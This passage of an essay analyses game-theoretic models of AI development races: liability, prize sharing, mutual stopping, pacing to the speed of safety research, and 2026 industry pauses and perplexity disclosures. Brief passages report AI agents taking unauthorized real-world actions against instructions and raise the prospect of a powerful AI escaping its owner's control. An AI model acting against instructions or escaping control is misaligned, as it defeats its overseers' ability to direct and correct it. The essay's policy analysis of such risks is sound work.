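B may believe the same about its own system, although at most one of them can be right. If both accepted A's estimates, B would deploy only if the technology were worth at least 7.5, compared with 2.5 if it thought the two systems equally safe. A trusted comparison of the systems could therefore slow the more dangerous actor, but it might also encourage the safer one to deploy too early.

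### Why badly chosen values are a stronger deterrent

In the earlier race to lock in values, the loss from haste restrained the leader because a follower could still use its own share of the resources perfectly. But if the leader's share were 80% and a hasty lock-in spoiled the follower's resources as much as the leader's, the leader would get 80% of whatever value survived and the follower 20%. Leading would then be better at any decision quality above zero, so A and B would each keep choosing to deliberate less than the other until neither deliberated at all.

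There are cases in between. If the leader wastes 40% of the value of its resources and half of that loss spreads, the follower loses 20% of the value of its own. The race then ends as follows:

| Part of the loss that spreads to the follower | Leader's decision quality | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.20 |
| Half | 14% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.03 |
| All | 0% | 0 |

A hasty choice of values could belong in any of these rows. If A fills its own star systems with monuments that A would have found pointless on reflection, B loses nothing. But B may lose as much as A if A locks in a hatred of B's way of life, or hands power to an AI that cares about neither of them.

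People may respond to a private loss less than theory implies. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, only the winner could suffer a setback. Two players who always chose the unsafe move could expect 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10% but only 7 when it was 90%, yet people were only slightly more careful at the higher risk.

### Making the leader pay or share

Liability restores some deterrence by giving the leader a loss that its rival doesn't share. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before they deploy an AI system, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. A disaster would do 20 in damage to each of A and B, so deployment benefits the two of them together only if the technology is worth at least 42. In a winner-takes-all race, they would deploy once it was worth 2. Tan calculates that a liability of twice D, or 40, would raise this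 threshold to 42.

Under that formula, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas under Tan's scheme it forfeits the deposit for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 20 is enough. Liability also doesn't remove the pressure to act at a loss. When the technology is worth 42, a leader facing Tan's liability can expect to lose 10, and it deploys because the follower would lose 10 too.

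Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks liability would work best against severe but survivable disasters. But even a small liability helps. In the example, a liability of 10 raises the value at which actors deploy from 2 to 12.

The alternative is to make losing less frightening. Under a *windfall clause*, developers promise in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. The follower's share has to reach

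(1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D),

or about 48% in the example, before the actors wait until the technology is worth 42. A less equal split does much less. Raising the follower's share from 10% to 40% raises the value at which they deploy only from 2.5 to 10. But at 48%, leader and follower both break even when the technology is worth 42, so sharing, unlike liability, also removes the pressure to deploy at a loss.

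Sharing can also make actors wait too long, since each may prefer to let the other pay for deployment and take the first risk. Choi and colleagues find that companies sometimes delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Tan considers some excess delay a useful safety margin, because people can recover from a late start but not from an existential disaster.

Both remedies require somebody to check what developers are doing. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the rivals are far from deployment. But a developer who learns that its rival is close may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing, so that the developer who is behind has less to fear from losing. A government could impose such rules on companies under its control. But two rival states have no authority above them to enforce the rules, and a winner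 with overwhelming power could refuse to share.

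## A race that stops only if both rivals stop

Rivals with no authority above them may still stop a dangerous race if each can see the other stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two rival companies would stop without such an agreement.

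The firms start level and advance at the same speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning from the technology it has. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms stop, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk at any moment depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, which Fudenberg and Koh call the frontier.

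### When a firm stops

Suppose B has already stopped. If A stops too, its profit stays constant and safe. If A advances a little further, its profit will be permanently higher by some percentage, but it may lose everything first. A should therefore continue as long as

proportional gain in profit > hazard rate,

with both measured per unit of time. The discount rate drops out, because the gain and the possible loss both apply to all of A's later profits.

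In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the firms compete for shares of a prize. If A has advanced for a time x and B for a time y, A's profit is proportional to

e^(βx) × e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is the size of A's prize, which grows with A's own technology at rate β. The second is A's share, and γ measures how much relative position affects it. When γ is zero, each firm's share is half regardless of position. Otherwise, A's proportional gain from advancing is β plus γ times B's share, so it is larger when B's share is larger. The hazard is λ₀e^(κx), where x is the frontier, so it starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ as the frontier advances.

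Let β be 0.3, κ 0.4 and λ₀ 0.2. If γ is zero, the gain from advancing is always 0.3, so both firms stop at x = 1.0, where the hazard reaches 0.3. If γ is 1, two level firms each gain 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 from advancing, so they have reason to go much further.

### The floor and the ceiling

The lowest point at which the race can end is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. With γ at 1, its gain is 0.3 + 1/(e^x + 1), which falls to the level of the hazard at about x = 1.9. In a real race, the last firm to stop faces a rival that has made some progress. This makes advancing more valuable, so the firm goes at least as far as the monopolist. The firms also can't stop simultaneously before this point, because each would do better to continue alone.

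The highest point is where a firm would stop even if its rival stood still beside it. For two level firms this is

(1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀],

or about 3.5 when γ is 1.

Neither firm goes past the ceiling. If A has already stopped, B stops when it reaches the ceiling, because its gain from advancing no longer exceeds the hazard. If both are still advancing when they reach the ceiling, A knows that B will see it stop and then stop too, as in the first case. Stopping therefore gives A a safe profit, with the two firms level. If A continues, the best outcome for A is that B stands still, and even then the extra profit isn't worth the risk. So A stops, and B stops for the same reason.

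Before the ceiling, a firm that is level with its rival does better to continue if the rival stops, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Beyond the ceiling, each firm wants to stop if the other does, as in the stag hunt. In that case, seeing the other's choice is enough to rule out the bad equilibrium, in which both continue.

| Importance of relative position, γ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the floor | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
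|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

The floor is lower at γ = 2 than at γ = 1 because a monopolist that has already won nearly the whole market has little left to gain.

The August version of the paper gives a test for where in this range the race ends. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the best point for the first firm to stop is the ceiling, both firms stop there together in every equilibrium. The example passes this test when γ is 1, so both firms stop at 3.5. When γ is 2, they stop at different points, both below 4.7. In that case, a firm that stops earlier makes its rival stop earlier too, and it may gain more from this than it loses by falling behind.

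Stopping at the ceiling is still a poor result for the firms. If they advance together, their shares stay at one half and only the prize grows, so both would prefer to stop at 1.0, as they do when relative position doesn't matter. With a discount rate of 10%, going to 3.5 gives each firm an expected payoff about 31% lower than stopping at 1.0, and lower than if neither had started.

### When news of a stop arrives late

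The ceiling depends on B seeing immediately that A has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that B finds out only after a random delay. Until then, B keeps advancing, which erodes A's profit and exposes both to disaster.

They illustrate this with a simpler race, in which a firm's profit grows at a rate a as it advances and shrinks at a rate b as its rival does. The hazard λ is constant and larger than a, so the ceiling is at the starting point and both firms would like to stop immediately. Suppose, with time in years, that a is 0.5, b is 0.25, λ is 1 and the discount rate r is 0.1. As multiples of a firm's current annual profit, the outcomes are worth:

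| What the firms do | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| A stops and B never finds out | 0.74 |

(Fudenberg and Koh also state the condition that r is larger than a − b, which their own numbers violate. The values above don't depend on it, because λ is large enough to keep them finite.)

Let ω be the rate at which news arrives, so that the average detection lag is 1/ω. Stopping first is worth 0.74 if the news never arrives and approaches 10 as the lag shrinks. It is worth more than racing forever when

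ω > ra/(λ − a + b),

which here is 1/15. If the average lag is longer than 15 years, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although stopping together is one too. If the lag is shorter, the race ends in every equilibrium, unless a disaster ends it first.

Fifteen years is a very lenient limit on the lag for a race that lasts one year on average before disaster. With a lag that long, B has only a one-in-sixteen chance of hearing in time that A has stopped. A would take that chance because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the limit would be 7 years.

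Faster news doesn't remove all delay, because each firm would like the other to stop first. With an average lag of a month, the firm that stops first gets 9.1, while a rival that stops as soon as it learns of this gets 9.6. The resulting war of attrition is short, because each month that both firms keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, more than it could gain by outlasting its rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the firms' average overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

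### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure the other is rational. Now suppose each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but it could also represent a government that doesn't believe in the danger, or one that would rather risk disaster than lose.

A then has two ways to help end the race. It can stop at a date when a rational B would also stop, or it can stop first and hope that B follows. Both are risky, because a B that never stops would leave A behind and still exposed. How confident A must be that B is rational depends on the detection lag. With the same numbers as before, the minimum probabilities are:

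| Average detection lag | For stopping together to be an equilibrium | For stopping first to beat racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.9% | 36% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |

With a lag of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. If that probability is below 8.7%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8.7% and 17%, stopping together and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Above 17%, no equilibrium makes two rational firms certain to race forever, and the chance that they do falls quickly as the probability rises. At 50%, that chance is at most 4.4%.

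A shorter lag makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational B follows sooner. But it also means A loses less by racing until it has confirmed that B stopped, and B is tempted to do the same. Stopping together therefore requires more trust when the lag is short.

Suppose each firm thinks the other is 8% likely to be rational. With a five-year lag, they could stop together in equilibrium. If better monitoring cuts the lag to two years or one, that equilibrium disappears, stopping first isn't yet worthwhile, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. At six months, stopping first becomes better than racing forever. But the guarantee is weak at this level of trust, because rational firms might still race forever most of the time.

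These trust levels are low only because the race is so deadly. If the hazard were 0.6 a year, two firms with a two-year lag would avoid racing to disaster only if each thought the other at least 38% likely to be rational. So belief in a rival's restraint matters most when the danger is real but moderate.

People in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han responded to danger less than the theory assumes, and real rivals may do the same. The winner's and loser's rates of unsafe play were more closely related when the risk was higher, so the pair's joint behavior may have mattered more then. But the loser was never in danger, so the game didn't test whether players would stop to save each other.

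### Why a greater hazard slows this race

In Tan's model, the size of the disaster has no effect on the race because each actor expects its rival to deploy anyway. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can end the danger by stopping, because its rival may then stop too. The firm therefore weighs advancing against safety.

If B could never learn that A had stopped, this difference would disappear. In the simpler race, stopping would be worth 1/(r + λ + b) to A and racing 1/(r + λ − a + b). Racing is better for every value of λ, because B would keep the danger going whatever A did. If B can learn that A has stopped, a larger λ makes racing less valuable relative to mutual safety, so A will stop first even if the news takes a long time to reach B. At a hazard of 2 a year, endless racing is ruled out as long as the average lag is no more than 35 years.

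A greater hazard also lowers the ceiling. If λ₀ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 in the contest example with γ = 1, the firms stop at 1.7 instead of 3.5, and the chance of disaster over the whole race falls from 78% to 63%. The chance falls only because both firms know the hazard and respond to it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The August version defends the assumption that stopping is irreversible by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure would be very costly for a firm. But a firm that pauses a project may keep both. If firms can restart, the argument for the ceiling fails. A threat to resume could push the frontier beyond the ceiling, or help the firms stop earlier than they otherwise would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies such pauses in a separate model.

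The argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops leaves one fewer for the others to watch. In the contest, however, the ceiling rises with the number of firms, since a firm that is level with more rivals has a smaller share and more to gain. With γ at 1, the ceiling is 3.5 with two firms, 3.9 with three and 4.5 with ten. If every active firm adds to the danger, the last one still decides by the hazard it creates on its own, so the extra danger doesn't lower the ceiling. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh suspect that a firm's exit might embolden the others in that case, by making it safer for them to continue.

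In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds less mutual restraint among three AI labs. They race through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, so the industry gets much less of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario, so they aren't evidence of how dangerous a real race would be. Gan's labs also choose one level of research for the whole period, so they can't make the step-by-step responses that produce the ceiling.

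The argument is also weaker if the firms are unequal. If A has a large lead and stops, B can catch up without moving the frontier, and so without adding to the danger in this model. A would then lose its lead even if B stopped as soon as the two were level. A may still stop if it fears disaster enough, as the leader does in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

The firms needn't know the level of technology at which disaster would strike. A constant hazard, for example, treats that level as unknown. But they do have to agree on the odds of disaster. Suppose that in the contest with γ = 1, A believes λ₀ is 0.2 and B believes it is 0.1. If A stopped at 3.5, B would continue alone to about 4.4, so the less worried firm would decide how much danger both faced. Firms might also learn about the hazard by watching each other, which can cause the delays that Choi and colleagues describe.

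The assumption that danger ends when development stops may matter most. A powerful AI system could escape its owner's control years after the owner stopped improving it. In Gan's main calibration, half the hazard at full speed comes from having such a system, and the other half comes from advancing to a better one.

If the hazard persists at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped, stopping no longer buys safety. It only prevents the hazard from rising further. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm whose rival has stopped should then continue as long as

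proportional gain in profit > λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the contest example with r at 0.1, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4. Two level firms gain 0.8 from advancing when γ is 1, so the ceiling disappears.

A higher level of danger can even prolong the race. When γ is zero, the firms still stop at 1.0 under this rule. If a constant 0.1 is added to the hazard at every stage, they would stop immediately if stopping ended all danger, but they continue to about 2.7 if the danger persists. Their future profits are already so insecure that they lose less from a further increase in risk, an effect Fudenberg and Koh call having "nothing left to lose".

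### If stopping means refraining from lock-in

For A and B, advancing means gathering the power to lock in their values, and stopping means giving up that option permanently and visibly. The reasoning behind the ceiling still applies, which is to consider what the last actor able to lock in would do. This is why visible restraint by A was enough in the first section's game when the leader's share was 75%, but not when it was 90%.

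A shared danger could change that. If locking in had more than an 11% chance of leaving nothing for anyone, B would expect less from locking in, even with a 90% share, than the 80 it gets when both refrain. Seeing A refrain would then be enough for B to refrain too, provided B agreed about the danger.

But lock-in may be harder to monitor than technical progress. The firms' profits change gradually, so A still has a reasonable share when B learns that A has stopped, whereas an actor that seizes most of the resources in one step leaves its rival no time to react. The outcome then depends on how quickly A can detect B's preparations, which may look much like ordinary economic or military growth.

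A bad choice of values might also harm only the actor that makes it, which would make restraint easier. Suppose that in the simpler race, a disaster ruined only the firm that caused it. Stopping alone would then be worth at least 2.9 to A, even if B never found out, while racing would be worth at most 1.7. A would have no reason to race unless B's progress eroded A's position much faster than in the example.

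Permanence is the hardest part to carry over from the firms to A and B. The firms stop because they have gone far enough and never need to advance again. A and B would refrain from lock-in in order to think, and each hopes to act on its conclusions eventually. If A gives up lock-in for good, it loses much of what it was deliberating for, but if it reserves the right to return, B can no longer count on A's restraint to last.

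## Slowing to the speed of safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two rival firms that choose how fast to develop a technology. Either can slow down, pause or speed up again at any moment, so if one speeds up, the other can too. A firm that has stopped for good cannot respond this way.

A firm's speed lies between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than racing, and sets a threshold, which is the most advanced technology that people can handle without danger. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the hazard rate may rise as that firm gets further ahead of safety research. *Pacing* means moving along the threshold at speed g.

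In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ended as soon as both firms stopped. Here, a firm that pauses beyond the threshold stays in danger until safety research catches up with it.

### What slowing down costs

Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β. If two evenly matched firms both race, each one's profit grows at α − β. If both slow to a fraction g of racing speed, each one's profit grows at g(α − β), so slowing down together lowers each firm's growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone lowers its growth rate by (1 − g)α, because its own progress slows and its rival's doesn't.

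The firms weigh these losses against the danger of racing. Since the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to a firm. If such a race is worth R times a firm's current profit per unit of time, and r is the discount rate, the effective hazard is

1/R − (r − α + β).

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
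|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The table compares a strategy of always racing with one of pacing wherever that is worthwhile. Both depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold.

Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace, so they have no coordination problem for an agreement to solve. Their interests conflict with those of everyone else, whose losses in a disaster the firms ignore. Between the cutoffs, the game resembles a stag hunt. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to slow down if the other never will.

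### A leader that slows down alone

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard, 0.9, is between them. One firm has reached the threshold, and its rival is 0.1 behind, a distance a racing firm covers in 0.1 time units.

If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 time units. The leader's profit stays constant until then, because its own progress adds as much as its rival's takes away. This safe period is worth 0.1504 times the leader's current rate of profit, and discounting reduces the value of what follows to 55%. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race too, which is worth 0.3448 from that point on. The leader's total is then 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396.

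| What the firms do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Leader races immediately | 0.3448 |
| Leader paces, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Leader paces, then both pace | 0.3699 |

If the leader slows down, it loses 1.5% if the rival doesn't join in and gains 7% if the rival does. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join in.

A larger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. With a lead of 0.2, it would need to be 48% confident that the rival would pace. With a lead above about 0.29, it would do better to race on than to slow down immediately, even if it were certain that the rival would pace. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a strong leader could pause and would probably still win. Here the rival can safely race up to the threshold, so a leader that waits there loses its whole lead.

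Pausing also becomes less attractive once the firms have passed the threshold. If the hazard beyond it is a constant 0.8, two tied firms that are already past it will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 0.1 time units. If it would take longer, both prefer to keep racing because waiting is too dangerous and unprofitable.

### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because pacing firms give up less growth. At a constant hazard of 0.6, with α and β as before, it can change the outcome completely:

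| Speed of safety research, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, since a racing firm's distance from the threshold grows more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the benefit to pacing, but it can limit that benefit. Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance, and r is 3. Even when safety research is almost as fast as racing, pacing is an equilibrium only if κ is at least about 2, and racing remains an equilibrium until κ is about 4.

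Patience matters only if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later stages. In the example with the effective hazard of 0.9, the discount rate is 3 and κ is about 6.4. Lowering the discount rate to 2 would raise the effective hazard to 1.12 and make pacing the only equilibrium. Raising it to 8 would lower the effective hazard to 0.41 and make racing the only equilibrium.

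### The threat of another race

Firms may also base their choices on what a rival has done. Under a *grim trigger*, each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh find that this strategy can sustain pacing if both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing and the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. The result holds for a much wider range of profit functions than the one they use elsewhere.

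The proviso keeps the threat credible, because below (1 − g)α a firm whose rival is racing does best to race too. Above that level the threat would not be credible, just as the threat of a price war was not in the first section, but the firms no longer need it.

A and B could use the same kind of threat. If B knows that A will resume preparing for lock-in as soon as B does, A's right to return gives B a reason to wait. The threat works only if A would notice in time that B had resumed.

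The threat of a permanent race would also be dangerous if either firm made mistakes. Firms in the model never misread each other, so neither has to carry out the threat. If false alarms occurred at any constant rate, one would sooner or later start a permanent race, which would eventually end in disaster. The strategy that depends only on current positions tolerates mistakes better, because after a small overshoot both firms pause until safety research has caught up and then resume pacing.

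Self-interest gives some protection even without a threat. If A pauses, B alone decides how far the frontier moves, and a disaster would ruin B too. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every equilibrium if r is larger than α, safety research is more than half as fast as racing, and both firms start at the threshold.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

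AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough late. In an extension of the model, each firm's technology stays hidden for a time L after development. Only released technology produces profits and danger.

Take the same example with a constant hazard of 0.8. If a firm could race forever without its rival responding, the four possible outcomes would be worth:

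| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.400 | 0.263 |
| **Firm races** | 0.435 | 0.357 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing can survive because the rival does respond, once it finds out.

Consider a firm that secretly starts to race. Until its rival finds out, its profit grows at α − βg = 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate of 3 and adding the hazard of 0.8 means that each later moment is worth less at a rate of 2.3. After L, the rival races too. The cheating firm's profit then grows at only 1, and the rate becomes 2.8. The total value of cheating is

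(1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L)/2.8.

The value of cheating rises from 0.357 when the rival notices immediately to 0.435 when it never does. Pacing is worth 0.4, which equals the value of cheating when e^(−2.3L) is 0.448, so the rival takes L = 0.35 to notice. If firms can hide their progress for longer than that, at least one of them will cheat. By then a cheating firm would have a lead of about 0.17, which its rival could never close while both raced.

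| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.8, a race lasts 1.25 time units on average before disaster, and the longest tolerable lag is a little over a quarter of that. These units can't be meaningfully converted into months, because the discount rate of 3 is an illustration, not an estimate. With any lag, however short, it is also an equilibrium for all competitors to race, so quick disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

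Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. Their assumption that unreleased technology is harmless is doubtful for AI. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic's models were being tested without their normal cyber safeguards. If unreleased models are dangerous too, firms have less reason to race in secret, but a firm that does so exposes its rival to a danger the rival doesn't know about.

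### From an open letter to partial pauses

The model's term for slowing down comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by an early count in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down. They wanted this effort because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

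John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters most between the model's two cutoffs, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the later version of *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatories, Ilya Sutskever warned that pacing would work only if it was international and could make things worse if done badly.

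By September, after AI agents had taken real-world actions against instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training. Axios stressed that neither company was stopping. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited the pauses to the July statement, though one popular commentator hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. In the model's terms, the firms paused after crossing the threshold, whereas pacing is meant to keep them from crossing it.

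*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed a plan with three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Parts of the second step would need government support because the law restricts coordination between competitors.

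The evaluators could shorten the detection lag. Amodei wants them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. But in the formal model, pacing depends on what the rival learns, so the lag stays the same if an evaluator finds a secret breakthrough and tells only the company's management.

Amodei also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He said researchers can learn much from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. In effect, he claims that g was once close to zero but is now large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

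The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon agreed that AI development should slow down. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough, their position is closer to a stag hunt, and better monitoring could change what they do. But monitoring wouldn't remove the pressure from investors. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors might punish a company for slowing down.

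### What a six-week delay bought

Eleven days after its shares began trading on November 19, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first. He also called for laws that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Such a law would directly impose the formal model's pacing rule.

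*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial. He argues that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the median estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland considers this slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one stage of its work while its other research continued, so its overall speed did not fall to anything like g. If the estimate is right, the delay probably also weakened Anthropic's competitive position much less than six weeks suggests, which makes it a weaker signal to rivals.

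Other measures would do more. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the delay would be short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes instead limiting the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable.

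| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
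| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year (Larsen and Dean) |

The estimates are less independent than they look, because Lifland, Larsen and Dean all write for the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is high. But unless the modelling is badly wrong, waiting periods of this length would not provide the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

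A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that this was more than a delay, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research, g, as fixed, so their model doesn't include this effect. If enough researchers moved, g would rise, which would make pacing easier to sustain for every company that could use the results.

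Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day period hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 85. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is also a serious problem for the theory, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms always know exactly where the threshold is and can safely move along its edge. Real companies would have to stay well behind their best guess of where it is, and they might disagree about that guess.

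Amodei and Lifland disagree about the speed of safety research. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In the model, slower safety research raises both cutoffs, which makes pacing harder to sustain the longer it would have to last.

### Finding a limit that rivals can check

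OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures, although publishing them shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the proposal to use this measure to set common limits on capability. Each company would adopt the limits and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

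This is the 2026 proposal closest to pacing as Fudenberg and Koh define it, because under it safety research determines when capability may advance. Publishing the figures also lets rivals see progress they would otherwise learn about only when a company released a model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures too.

However, Kaplan objects to basing a limit on perplexity because this measure does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Such a limit would miss much of what makes models capable, and would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

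Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to measure the gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did among the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if companies had no other way to improve.

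In the model, firms under a perfectly enforced perplexity cap would still move at a speed of about 0.5. That would keep them behind the threshold only if safety research were at least half as fast as racing. A firm could also honour the cap while secretly putting all its resources into reinforcement learning, and rivals monitoring perplexity would not detect this.

Larsen and Dean propose instead that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable, with an independent auditor checking the reports. This would reveal a shift in effort before it produced a new model, and it could cover reinforcement learning. It would be worse than perplexity at revealing gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of the evaluation group METR, who prefers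 perplexity to raw computing power for this reason, since better use of the same computers accounts for much of the recent acceleration. Each measure can reveal changes the other misses, so publishing both would make it harder for a company to hide cheating.

### Pausing first or only together

People often object to a pause by saying that China would race ahead. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, mocks this reply. A supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone. The supporter would rather discuss the real difficulties, that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat in secret.

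The case against pausing alone is that it uses up a lead. If the United States slows down now and China doesn't, the United States will have less time to pause later, when the danger may be greater and researchers may learn more from each month. Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese analysis published by Fudan University also calls participation by both countries essential.

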